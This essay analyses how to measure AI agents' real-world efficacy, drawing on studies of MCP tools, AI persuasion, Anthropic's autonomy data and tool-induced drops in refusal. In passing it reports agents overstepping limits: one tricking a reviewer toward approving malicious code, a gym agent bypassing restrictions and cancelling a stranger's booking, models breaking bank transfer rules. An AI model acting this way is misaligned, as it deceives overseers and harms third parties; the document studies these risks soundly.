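Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, searched the code-hosting site GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star from a user. He added servers from a registry called Smithery and checked his coverage against two popular lists. He removed duplicates and entries without stars, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to exclude documentation and unrelated code, and kept only servers with clearly defined tools. These steps reduced 73,338 candidates to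 19,388 servers.

The same model sorted the tools into three classes. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools directly modify something outside the agent, such as by editing a file or steering a drone. A server often has tools from more than one class, such as one tool that reads files and another that edits them. Human experts who labelled samples themselves agreed with the model 81% of the time (Fleiss' kappa 0.7).

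Stein also separated constrained environments, such as a single company's payment service, from general ones, such as the open web or a whole computer. The model labelled each server once and applied that label to all its tools. Agreement with human experts was lower, at 72%, with a kappa of only 0.3. A constrained environment isn't necessarily safe, because a tool that can only transfer cryptocurrency counts as constrained.

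To estimate use, Stein matched 3,854 of the servers to monthly download figures from the software registries NPM and PyPI. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads to 65% over the 16 months. Among servers from registered companies, they rose from 21% to 71%. Tools for general environments rose from 41% to 50%, and 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers involved the ability to act. Much of the growth came from tools that control a browser or computer.

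The published tools and the downloads give quite different pictures of the same ecosystem:

| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| Any class, in a general environment | 14.3% | 45.4% |

The first column measures the access that developers could give an agent. No single agent has all 177,436 tools. The second column is closer to use, but it also mostly records access, because a download suggests that somebody has made a tool available to an agent, not that the agent has called it. Stein says that the figures count installations and may mainly show which tools developers are trying out.

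His method of assigning downloads to tools adds to the problem, because it treats one installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server has one tool for reading files and another for deleting them, and an agent reads 1,000 files and deletes none, the study would still count one use of each tool. The rise from 27% to 65% is therefore good evidence that developers are installing more tools that let agents act, but much weaker evidence that agents are spending more of their time acting.

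The download figures also leave out private copies, cached installations and many servers that run remotely. Because 13 servers account for 79.3% of NPM downloads, a few wrong labels could noticeably change the trend. Records of actual tool calls would be a closer measure of realized impact. Anthropic has used such records to estimate the share of its agents' actions that are irreversible.

Stein's measure of stakes has a similar limitation. He matched each tool to an occupation and scored the occupation using a US survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations. Tools for high-stakes occupations usually did the less consequential parts of the job, such as processing medical images rather than authorizing prescriptions. An occupation's score can therefore overstate the stakes of what a tool does.

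Evidence of availability has the clear advantage of coming early. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added one to Claude and eight months before OpenAI added one to ChatGPT. The number of MCP servers that could execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. A financial regulator could use these counts to prepare before agents were making many payments.

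### An unused administrator account

Suppose a company has a maintenance agent that restarts programs when they crash overnight. The engineer who set it up gave it a full administrator account, because creating a narrower one would have taken longer. In its first year the agent restarts 4,000 programs and does nothing else. Its account also lets it delete every system the company runs, along with the backups.

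Suppose the assessor takes the company's systems as the environment and treats them as physical. The agent's potential impact is then comprehensive, which scores E.5 on the efficacy matrix. Its actual impact has been local and temporary, which counts as constrained control and scores E.3.

If the engineer replaces the account with one that can only restart programs, the score for potential impact falls from E.5 to E.3. The score for realized impact doesn't change, although the company has removed the agent's ability to destroy its systems. Potential impact is the better guide for deciding what access to grant.

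Someone who prefers realized impact can reply that 4,000 uneventful jobs should affect the score. If another agent with the same account had already deleted a system without permission, the company would have more reason to worry about that agent, yet both would score E.5. That is a fair reason to investigate the other agent first. But the maintenance agent's record comes from ordinary jobs done with its current model, so it is weak evidence of what the agent would do if an attacker hid instructions in an error message or if the company installed a new model.

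The company could also record both scores and look for large gaps between them. A gap of two levels suggests that the agent has access it doesn't need, but doesn't prove it, because some powers are for emergencies. For example, an agent that can cut the electricity during a fire should keep that power even if there hasn't been a fire.

### Weighting effects by probability

Expected impact is a compromise between the two scores. It includes everything an agent could do, but gives less weight to effects that are unlikely:

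expected impact = Σ p(e) × s(e)

The sum covers each effect e that the agent might cause in a year, where p(e) is the probability of the effect and s(e) is its size, for example in dollars.

Suppose the maintenance agent has a 50% chance each year of restarting the wrong program at a bad moment, which would cost $20,000. Deleting all the company's systems would cost $50 million. The restart adds $10,000 to the expected impact. The deletion adds $500 if its probability is 1 in 100,000, but $500,000 if its probability is 1 in 100. The total is therefore $10,500 or $510,000, depending on the probability of a deletion that has never happened.

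We can't tell from the agent's record which is right. If an event happens at a constant average rate and nobody has seen it in T years, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3 ÷ T per year. A year without a deletion is compatible with a rate as high as three deletions a year. The deletion risk matters less than the routine mistakes only if its annual probability is below 1 in 5,000. Showing this with 95% confidence from the record alone would take 15,000 years without a deletion.

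A company could get the same evidence by observing 15,000 similar agents for one year, but only if their failures were independent. As Stein points out, many agents run on the same few models, and a fault in one model affects every agent built on it. Even after a year in which none of the agents failed, an update could make thousands of them fail together.

Engineers can split the probability into parts and estimate one of them by testing. Suppose they plant malicious instructions in a copy of the system 1,000 times and the agent obeys 20 times, or 2%. If the chance that real attackers reach the agent in a given year is 1%, the probability of a deletion by this route is 0.01 × 0.02, or 1 in 5,000, which adds $10,000 to the expected impact. The engineers can refine the 2% estimate by repeating the test, but the 1% depends on the attackers. If the attackers learned about the administrator account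 and were certain to reach the agent every year, this route would add $1 million instead.

There is also some disagreement about whether a measure of an agent's power should include its inclinations. Economists have debated this for power indices, which measure each voter's influence over a group's decisions. In *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, Napel and Widgrén (2005) reply to the claim that these indices should ignore what voters want. They argue that preferences help determine both potential and actual outcomes.

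Expected impact describes what an agent is likely to do, so an agent that is less inclined to obey attackers gets a lower score. This makes it a better guide to how much a company should spend on supervision, but also a measure of risk more than of efficacy. If a new model obeyed malicious instructions half as often, the expected loss from attacks would halve, but the agent's account could still delete just as much. Singapore's framework lists the factors for impact and likelihood separately, which avoids mixing the two.

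An average can also hide a loss the company could not survive. A certain loss of $10,000 a year and a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of losing $50 million have the same expected impact, but only the second could bankrupt the company. An assessor who reports expected impact should therefore also report the largest possible loss.

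## Does acting through people count for less?

An agent that works through people usually has a lower expected impact than one that takes the same actions itself, because people sometimes refuse. In the efficacy matrix, an agent with the same degree of control likewise scores one level lower in a mediated environment than in a physical one.

Suppose the recommending trader advises its investor to sell everything during a brief market panic. The executing trader would sell immediately, but the investor may have information the trader lacks, or may wait until the next morning, when prices have recovered.

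The right discount depends on how often people refuse an agent's harmful suggestions. If each level of the matrix represents ten times as much impact as the one below, a discount of one level is correct when people follow one in ten of those suggestions. An investor who follows nine in ten provides much less protection than the matrix's discount implies.

### AI against expert persuaders

An agent may also be able to make people refuse less often. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

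In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy proposals. They then exchanged text messages with a human or an AI persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers used six AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and instructed them to persuade by providing information. They did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

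The human persuaders were 56 debaters with strong incentives. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals by vote, were paid for about eight hours of research each, and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Increase in agreement over the control group (points) | AI's further advantage (points) |
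|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament among online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to different groups of humans. Forty-three of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. This did not significantly improve their results, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

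In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI increased it by about 21p.

These results weaken the assumption that a human intermediary greatly reduces an AI system's influence. They don't show how often people would follow harmful advice, because a 13-point change in attitude does not mean a 13% chance of doing something dangerous. The participants had chosen to take paid online surveys, and they were talking to strangers about small donations or policies they could not change. An investor with $10 million at stake might be much harder to persuade. Human persuaders might also do better face to face, or with people who already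 trust them.

In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. But donors who lose their enthusiasm don't get their first donation back, so a temporary change of mind can still have a lasting effect.

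### When a person is a real check

To check an agent's advice properly, a person needs some information that doesn't come from the agent. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Prior knowledge helped only a little. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. An accountant who compares a payment request with the original contract is therefore a better check than one who reads only the agent's explanation.

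The person also needs time to think. The AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and persuaders who made more claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. A company could use similar limits to strengthen a human check, although an AI as persuasive as a coached debater could still influence the person considerably. A compulsory delay before large decisions might also help, but the follow-up took place months later, so it doesn't show whether a day would be long enough.

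Human reviewers sometimes stop an agent. According to a newsletter from the vendor Holistic AI (2026), an agent in a UK AI Security Institute test tried and failed to trick a reviewer into approving malicious code. The institute concluded that human vigilance had helped but was not a reliable technical barrier.

Adding more people can make the check stronger or weaker, depending on how many of them have to agree. Suppose each employee has a 1% chance of granting an improper request, independently of the others. If a payment needs two signatures, the chance that both employees sign is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. But if an agent wants a password and any one of 100 employees can provide it, the chance that it succeeds is:

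1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The calculation for two signatures is also optimistic, because an argument that persuades one employee is more likely to persuade a colleague with the same information.

When a chatbot advises the public, each user makes a separate decision and nobody can refuse on behalf of the rest. The expected harm is then:

number of users × share who follow the advice × harm from each person who does

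If one user in ten follows a piece of bad advice, ten users are enough to cancel the matrix's discount, assuming a user who follows it does as much harm as an agent acting directly would. With ten million users, the chatbot would cause 10,000 harmful decisions even if only one user in 1,000 followed the advice. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that exposure to digital content varies far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure. They also note that login and identity checks may keep an AI from reaching its targets, and that 14-minute conversations are hard to arrange unless people are paid to take part.

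### Blame and causal effect

An AI's impact through people can look smaller than it is because observers focus on the human who acted. Carro and Lagnado tested this by reversing the roles in their story about bank hacking. In one version, an AI told a person to make money by hacking bank accounts. In another, it only told the person to make money, and the person chose to hack. Participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI.

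In the original stories, where the AI does the hacking, participants also rated how much each party was to blame and how likely the losses would have been without that party's contribution, again from 0 to 100.

| Story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user | Likelihood of losses without the AI | Likelihood of losses without the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 47.4 | 86.7 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
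| User asks for money and AI chooses to hack | 73.7 | 49.7 | 19.0 | 41.0 |
| AI also chooses the goal | 73.2 | 49.4 | 29.1 | 48.3 |

When the user ordered the hacking, participants blamed the user much more than the AI, but they did not think the losses depended significantly more on either one. Blame seems to have depended on who decided to commit the crime. An efficacy score should instead depend on how much difference the agent made, and an AI that breaks into accounts on command makes a large difference.

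An agent does not cause less just because a human is also a cause. If the losses required both an order and a program that could carry it out, removing either would have prevented them. Participants seem to have accepted this, since their average causality ratings for the two parties in the first story add up to 144, well over 100.

The answers about what would have happened are opinions about a fictional event, but an experiment with a control group can measure the difference directly. Comparison with the control group shows that about 21p of the average donation to Save the Children after an AI conversation would not have been given without the conversation, even though every donor chose freely and an observer might credit the donors with the whole amount.

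### Direct digital action

The matrix has no type for direct digital action, so some agents are hard to place in it. When the database agent deletes a company's customer data, the environment isn't simulated, because the database is live and nobody can reset it. It isn't mediated either, because the command takes effect without a human. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define a physical environment partly by the handling of tangible objects, and the agent handles none. The same is true of a bank transfer.

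One assessor could argue for the physical column because the definition also includes lasting changes and irreversible consequences. Another could choose the mediated column because the data matters only to the people who use it. If both agreed that the agent had intermediate control, the first would rate it E.4 and the second E.3. Chan and colleagues' criterion of directness avoids this problem because it depends only on whether a human intervenes.

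In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported a small example of direct digital action. A man it called Andrew had asked his AI assistant, which ran on the agent software OpenClaw, to book his gym classes. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the agent got around the gym's restrictions and booked classes months in advance. Andrew, who was fourth on a waitlist, then asked whether it could move him up. The booking software did not check whether a user had the right to cancel someone else's place. The agent tried cancelling the first person's place and succeeded, which moved Andrew up to third. He asked the agent to put the other person back, but it could not.

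Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), published a notice about the incident the next day, relying on ABC's report. Information Age noted that some readers doubted the story because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products. The reported action is simple enough to test the matrix with, even if some details are wrong. Its effect was minor, so the agent had constrained control, but the score is E.2 or E.3 depending on which column the assessor chooses.

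The incident also shows that the human in the loop may not be the person harmed. ASD recommends that a human review and approve an agent's actions, particularly when they might affect other users. Andrew might well have refused to approve the cancellation, since he tried to reverse it. A less considerate user would have gained a place by approving it, and the person on the waitlist would have had no say either way.

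Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes a similar pattern in dozens of AI breaches, in which humans set the goal and agents improvised the means. Carro and Lagnado's second story has the same structure, so their participants would probably have blamed the gym agent more than Andrew. That difference in blame might matter in a dispute over compensation, but it wouldn't help an assessor choose which column to use.

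### Possible repairs

The simplest fix is to rename the physical column "direct" and include any action outside a simulation that takes effect without a human. The gym agent would then clearly score E.3, and the database agent would score E.4 if it had intermediate control. The matrix would still have 12 cells, and Waymo's car would still score E.4. The disadvantage is that the column would group a cancelled booking, which staff can restore, with a robot's collision with a pedestrian.

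A second option is to add a digital environment as a fourth type. Zhu and Cai's 2026 review, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, provides some precedent, as it covers digital, social, virtual and physical environments. If the digital column went between the mediated and physical ones, and assessors still added the ranks, the highest score would rise from 5 to 6. Waymo's car would move from E.4 to E.5 without any change to the car, so old and new scores would not be comparable.

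The new column would also make the ranking depend more on the decision to add the two scores. Excluding observers, the number of pairs in which one cell has more control and the other has a more consequential environment would double from 9 to 18. Some results would be odd. A robot vacuum cleaner with constrained control of a physical environment would score 4 (1 + 3), the same as a trading agent with intermediate control of a digital environment (2 + 2), even if the trading agent managed $10 million.

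The third option is to score separately whether a human can stop the agent and how much is at stake, instead of using the type of environment as a substitute for both. The table compares this with the four-column matrix.

| Agent | Score with a digital column | Control | Human check | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym agent | E.3 | Constrained | None | Low |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | E.4 | Constrained | None | Low |
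| Trading agent with $10 million | E.4 | Intermediate | None | High |
| Medical chatbot with ten million users | E.2 | Constrained | Weak | High |

The separate scores distinguish the vacuum cleaner from the trading agent. They also draw attention to the chatbot, which has the lowest score in the four-column matrix even though its advice could harm thousands of people.

This would expand the agentic profile from four scores to six, because efficacy would become three scores. With four levels of control and three levels for each of the other two, there would be 36 combinations instead of 12. Assessors would also need a rule for stakes that covered both the harm to each person and the number of people.

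The human check is itself hard to grade. Feng and colleagues' five user roles, an obvious starting point, describe autonomy, which the profile already scores. They also apply only to the agent's own user, so they would not cover a stranger who receives a persuasive message from the agent.

A regulator who wanted a single threshold would have to recombine the separate scores and decide how to weigh a weak human check against high stakes. For a first screening, renaming the physical column and recording the number of people affected next to the score would probably be enough. The full set of scores is more useful when an agent advises millions of people or can move large sums.

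## Does efficacy vary independently of autonomy, generality and capability?

Efficacy may overlap with the other scores in an agentic profile, just as a separate score for the human check would partly repeat the autonomy score. An assessor could then count one safeguard twice, or spend time recording two scores that always rise and fall together.

Someone who calls efficacy independent of another property could mean any of three things:

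- The concepts differ, so a system could in principle have a lot of one property and little of the other.
- The scores are uncorrelated, so a real system's score on one property gives no clue to its score on the other.
- People can change one property and leave the other as it was.

Efficacy can vary independently of autonomy, generality and capability, even if it is correlated with them in practice. Similarly, taller buildings usually hold more people, but the number of occupants can change while the height stays the same. A fire inspector records both because a one-storey nightclub can be crowded.

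A regulator needs efficacy to be a distinct concept and to differ from autonomy, generality and capability in some cases that matter, but efficacy can still correlate with them. A company choosing a remedy has a greater need to know whether people can change efficacy by itself, because a new tool or restriction might also change the agent in other ways.

### Where the definitions overlap

Efficacy and capability are different concepts, but efficacy as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define it depends partly on capability. Suppose the database agent often writes commands that the database rejects. If the company installs a better model, the agent gains more control over the database, so its efficacy may rise even though its permissions stay the same. The better model would have no control over the database if it ran in a chat window that wasn't connected to it.

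Efficacy also overlaps with generality. In the preprint's wording, an agent has intermediate impact when it makes lasting changes across several parameters or systems, which is easier for an agent that works in many domains. A controller that moves a single valve might therefore seem to have only minor impact, even if the valve holds back poisonous gas. An assessor can avoid this mistake by considering the consequences of a change instead of counting what the agent can change.

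The overlap with autonomy is more serious, because a single change can lower both scores. Suppose the payments agent has intermediate control, and the assessor puts bank transfers in the physical column because they take effect without a human. The agent pays routine invoices by itself, so it has autonomy level A.4 and efficacy level E.4. If the company then requires the accountant to approve every payment, autonomy falls to A.3, the level for agents that rely on people for critical decisions. Efficacy also falls to E.3, because the environment becomes mediated when every effect requires a human decision.

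This can make the scores look related when the underlying facts are not. Consider four payments agents that differ in their control and in whether the accountant must approve every payment:

| Control | Approval required | Autonomy | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | No | A.4 | E.3 |
| Intermediate | No | A.4 | E.4 |
| Constrained | Yes | A.3 | E.2 |
| Intermediate | Yes | A.3 | E.3 |

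Control and approval are unrelated here, since each level of control appears once with approval and once without. But the rank correlation between autonomy and efficacy is 0.71, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). If the assessor ignored approval when choosing the environment, the efficacy scores would be 3, 4, 3 and 4, and the correlation would be 0.

A defender of the matrix can reasonably argue that both scores should fall, because an approval requirement reduces both an agent's freedom and what it can bring about without help. But a regulator who relaxed one rule because of the lower autonomy score and another because of the lower efficacy score would be relying on the same accountant's review for both decisions, and both scores would be wrong if the accountant stopped reading the requests.

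The overlap also rules out some combinations. An agent that needs approval for every action works in a mediated environment, which caps its score at E.4, even if one careless approval would black out a country.

Approval and mediation can occur separately. A dispatch program that assigns routes to a thousand couriers works through people, but it may not need anyone to approve its decisions. An assessor could separate the two by counting approval only under autonomy, and calling an environment mediated only when people have to interpret the agent's output or carry it out. The payments agent would then keep its E.4 after the company brought in the accountant. A regulator could not learn about the accountant from that score, but could tell from the lower autonomy score that somebody was checking.

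### Systems that separate the properties

Real and imagined systems show that the concepts differ despite these overlaps.

| System | Efficacy | Autonomy | Generality | Model capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway signal controller | High | High | Low | Low |
| General chatbot without tools | Low | Low | High | High |
| Trading agent on a practice exchange | Low | High | Low | High |
| Demolition robot that makes one programmed cut per command | High | Low | Low | Low |

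A railway signal controller does one job and may run on simple software, but a wrong signal could make two trains collide. A chatbot can discuss medicine, law and poetry, but it can affect the world only if somebody acts on what it writes. A regulator who used generality or model capability as a proxy for efficacy would supervise the chatbot more closely than the signal controller.

The trading agent and the demolition robot show that efficacy can vary independently of autonomy. The trading agent makes its own decisions but trades only with simulated money. The robot waits for a command before each cut and follows its program exactly, but its cuts to the wall can't be undone.

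Four examples are enough to show that high efficacy can occur without high autonomy, generality or capability, but not how often it does. If nearly every high-efficacy agent in use were also highly autonomous, a regulator might need only the autonomy score and a short list of exceptions.

### Correlations in the published profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four agentic profiles provide a little data on whether efficacy varies independently of the other dimensions. From lowest to highest efficacy, the systems are AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools and Waymo's car. Their autonomy ranks, also from lowest to highest, are 2.5, 1, 2.5 and 4 respectively, because AlphaGo and Claude tie and share the average of second and third place. The rank correlation between efficacy and autonomy is 0.63.

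The table gives this correlation and the corresponding ones for goal complexity and generality. The last column gives the correlations if AlphaGo's efficacy is scored as E.3, the matrix's score for comprehensive control of a simulated environment, instead of E.1.

| Rank correlation of efficacy with | Published scores | AlphaGo at E.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal complexity | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Autonomy | 0.63 | 1.00 |
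| Generality | 0.32 | −0.50 |

Changing one debatable score makes efficacy match autonomy perfectly and reverses the sign of efficacy's correlation with generality. The published figures are therefore not evidence that efficacy correlates strongly with goal complexity or only weakly with generality.

Even the correlation of 0.95 could easily be luck. Two of the systems tie on goal complexity, so there are 12 ways to assign the four goal complexity scores to the four systems. Only one of them gives a correlation as high as 0.95. A random assignment would do this well one time in 12, which is more often than the usual threshold of one in 20 allows.

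The correlations also depend on which systems Kasirzadeh and Gabriel picked. Choosing the railway controller and the demolition robot instead of Claude and Waymo would have changed the figures, even though the properties of agents in general would have been the same.

A better sample would be drawn at random from a list of agents in use, such as a regulator's register. Separate raters would score each property without seeing the other scores, so that one rater's impression that an agent is powerful could not raise all its scores. They would also rate each deployment separately, because a product may have different permissions at different companies.

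The sample would need to be large. A correlation of 0.6 among 30 agents would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.31 to 0.79, using a standard approximation. With 400 agents, the interval would be about 0.53 to 0.66. The 30 products in the AI Agent Index would be too few, and each had to reach autonomy level A.3 to be included. Leaving out less autonomous products could hide a correlation that exists across the full range of autonomy.

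Even a precise estimate of the correlation between autonomy and efficacy could become outdated, because the correlation depends partly on companies' decisions. If companies gave autonomy only to agents that could do little damage, the correlation would be negative. If competition later led them to stop requiring approval for their most powerful agents' actions, it could become positive, even with the same definitions.

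### A million tool calls

The largest relevant dataset is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examines how people used agents in late 2025 and early 2026. It draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, through which thousands of customers run their own agents, and on data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code but sees only separate tool calls from the API.

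Claude rated each API call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means the action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and 10 means it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means the agent seems to be following explicit instructions, and a high score means it seems to be operating independently. Anthropic did not set criteria for each number and says the scores are better for comparing actions than for judging any one of them. It grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores in each.

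| What the agents were doing | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals access keys in ordinary software | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Showing patients' medical records to users who ask for them | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Installing bug fixes in live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
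| Checking that a system is running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Anthropic plotted every cluster by its average risk and average autonomy. Most were low in risk, while autonomy varied much more. Only a few clusters were high in both, and Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest clusters were security tests, not real attacks.

The high-risk, high-autonomy corner would be sparse even if risk and autonomy were unrelated. Suppose 5% of clusters are high in risk and 20% are high in autonomy. If the two are independent, only 1% of clusters will be high in both. A sparse corner therefore doesn't by itself show that people deliberately keep risky agents under control. To find out whether they do, a researcher would have to compare the number of clusters in the corner with the number expected by chance.

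The ten individual clusters that Anthropic lists can't be used to answer this question. Five were chosen for high average risk and five for high average autonomy, and the rank correlation between the two scores is about −0.40. Choosing clusters this way tends to produce a negative correlation because it leaves out those that are low on both.

Anthropic also estimated that 80% of tool calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73% figure is probably too high, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, though it was nearly always right when it reported no involvement.

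These averages are reassuring, but they don't determine how many irreversible actions happened without a human involved, which is what a regulator would most like to know. About 8,000 calls in the sample, or 0.8%, were irreversible. If these were as likely as any others to have a human involved, about 2,200 of them would have had none. The number could be near zero if people supervised nearly all irreversible actions, or all 8,000 if they supervised only reversible ones. A profile that records both reversibility and human involvement for the same agent would provide the actual number.

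### Why risk is not efficacy

Anthropic's risk score is the closest thing to efficacy in this dataset, but it measures something else. An agent that displays medical records has an average risk of 4.4 because it could expose private information, although it may be unable to change them. An agent that trades cryptocurrency has an average risk of only 2.2, but it would probably rank higher on efficacy than the medical records agent because its trades take effect directly and may be impossible to undo.

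The risk score also describes single actions, so a call that reads one harmless file gets a low score even if the agent has a full administrator account. Risk covers only harm, whereas an agent that can restart a hospital's generator during a power cut has considerable efficacy even if a mistake is very unlikely.

The data have other limits, most of which Anthropic acknowledges. They cover one company's models, and software engineering accounts for nearly half the calls. Anthropic can't always tell a real action from a simulated one, or see whether a customer's staff review the results later. Because Anthropic sampled individual calls, an agent that edits 500 files has far more chances to appear than one that makes a single $2 million payment. Anthropic also excluded clusters with too few customers, so if only one electricity company let an agent run its grid, that use might not appear on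 the plot.

The same Claude model scored both risk and autonomy for agents that run on Claude, and Anthropic's privacy rules prevent its staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand. If an alarming conversation led the model to raise both scores, the plot would show a connection that came from the rater rather than from the agents. Using a separate rater for each score would help detect this.

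### Changing the tools or the model

Correlations don't show what happens when a company changes an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect some changes to affect several scores, and give the example that better reasoning may increase both autonomy and goal complexity. They don't test this, but other researchers have experimented with changing an agent's tools while keeping its model the same.

In *OSWorld-MCP*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) gave models 361 computer tasks, such as copying a spreadsheet column to a new sheet. In one condition, the models could use only basic operations such as clicking and typing. In the other, they could also call specialized tools, which often replaced several clicks with one command. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each of four models completed within 15 steps, averaged over three runs.

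| Model | Basic operations only | With added tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.4 | 20.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.3 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11.4 | 15.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2 | 35.3 |

The same tools helped some models much more than others. Gemini-2.5-Pro did worse than Qwen2.5-VL without the tools but better with them. An assessor therefore couldn't work out an agent's control by adding separate scores for the model and the tools. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may gain more or less from the same tools, which is another reason to test the actual combination of model and tools.

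More tools can reduce performance. Jia and colleagues normally showed a model only the tools for the application it was using. When they gave Gemini-2.5-Pro all 158 tools, its success rate fell from 20.5% to 15.5%, apparently because the long list of descriptions made it less likely to use them. The agent still had every tool it had before. An assessor who scored potential impact by counting tools would have raised the agent's score even though it had become less competent.

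Putting a person between an agent and its environment can also change how much control the agent has. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested agents on telephone support problems, such as a phone with no mobile data. In one mode, the agent operated all the tools itself, including the phone's settings. In the other, it had to tell a simulated user what to do. With the same model and problems, success fell by around 20% when the agent had to work through the user.

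This result suggests that moving an agent to a mediated environment may also lower its degree of control, so an assessor who uses the efficacy matrix should grade control again after the move. The simulation may have caused part of the drop, because the user was another language model and made errors in 16% of cases. The result also comes from a single domain. The simulated user was trying to cooperate, whereas an investor who distrusted the recommending trader might reduce the trader's control much further.

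Tools can affect an agent's willingness to act as well as its ability. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same harmful requests with and without tools. All eight refused less often when they had tools and were told to use them than in ordinary conversation, with drops of 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. A prompt encouraging the models to use tools made little consistent difference when no tools were available. But refusals fell when the models could see the relevant tools, even if the researchers told them to reply in words.

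Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, report a similar effect in a simulated bank with a $1,000 limit on each transfer. Without tools, Llama 3.1 never gave advice that broke the bank's rules. With tools, it broke the rules or tried to in 63% of ordinary requests. The other model, Mistral 7B, broke no rules in ordinary requests, but broke them in 76% of cases when the prompt described the transfer as an internal adjustment. This evidence is weaker because it covers two older models and one task, and because a model without tools has no way to make a forbidden transfer. The abstract also states that both models complied perfectly without tools, while the results show Mistral giving advice that broke the rules in up to 18% of cases, depending on the type of prompt.

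Willingness to refuse isn't one of the four scores in an agentic profile, so the profile might not show this change. A company that gave its chatbot access to a payment system would expect the chatbot's efficacy to rise. It might also assume that the chatbot would still refuse a fraudulent request because it had refused one in conversation. Rodríguez and colleagues' results are a good reason to test that assumption with the payment tool connected.

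Replacing an agent's model with a more capable one can also raise the agent's efficacy, even if the company doesn't change any permissions. The new model may get into systems that nobody connected it to, as agents did during several evaluations in 2026.

### Changing autonomy

Autonomy seems easier to change by itself, as Feng and colleagues argue, and Anthropic's data from Claude Code give this some support. By default, users must approve each of Claude Code's actions, but they can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

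Switching to automatic approval gives the agent more freedom without giving it a better model. Comparing new and experienced users doesn't prove that experience causes people to switch, because those who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Experienced users interrupted Claude in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so some of them seem to monitor the agent as it works instead of approving its actions in advance.

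The longest periods of independent work also grew without an obvious link to new models. A turn lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. Anthropic points out that the rise was smooth, whereas model improvements alone would probably have caused a jump at each release. The number of users was also growing quickly and their projects were changing, so the trend can't show how much each cause contributed.

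Autonomy increased with task complexity. A human seemed to be involved in 87% of API calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step is less practical when a task has hundreds of steps. A company that gives its agent more complex goals may therefore also give it more autonomy without deciding to.

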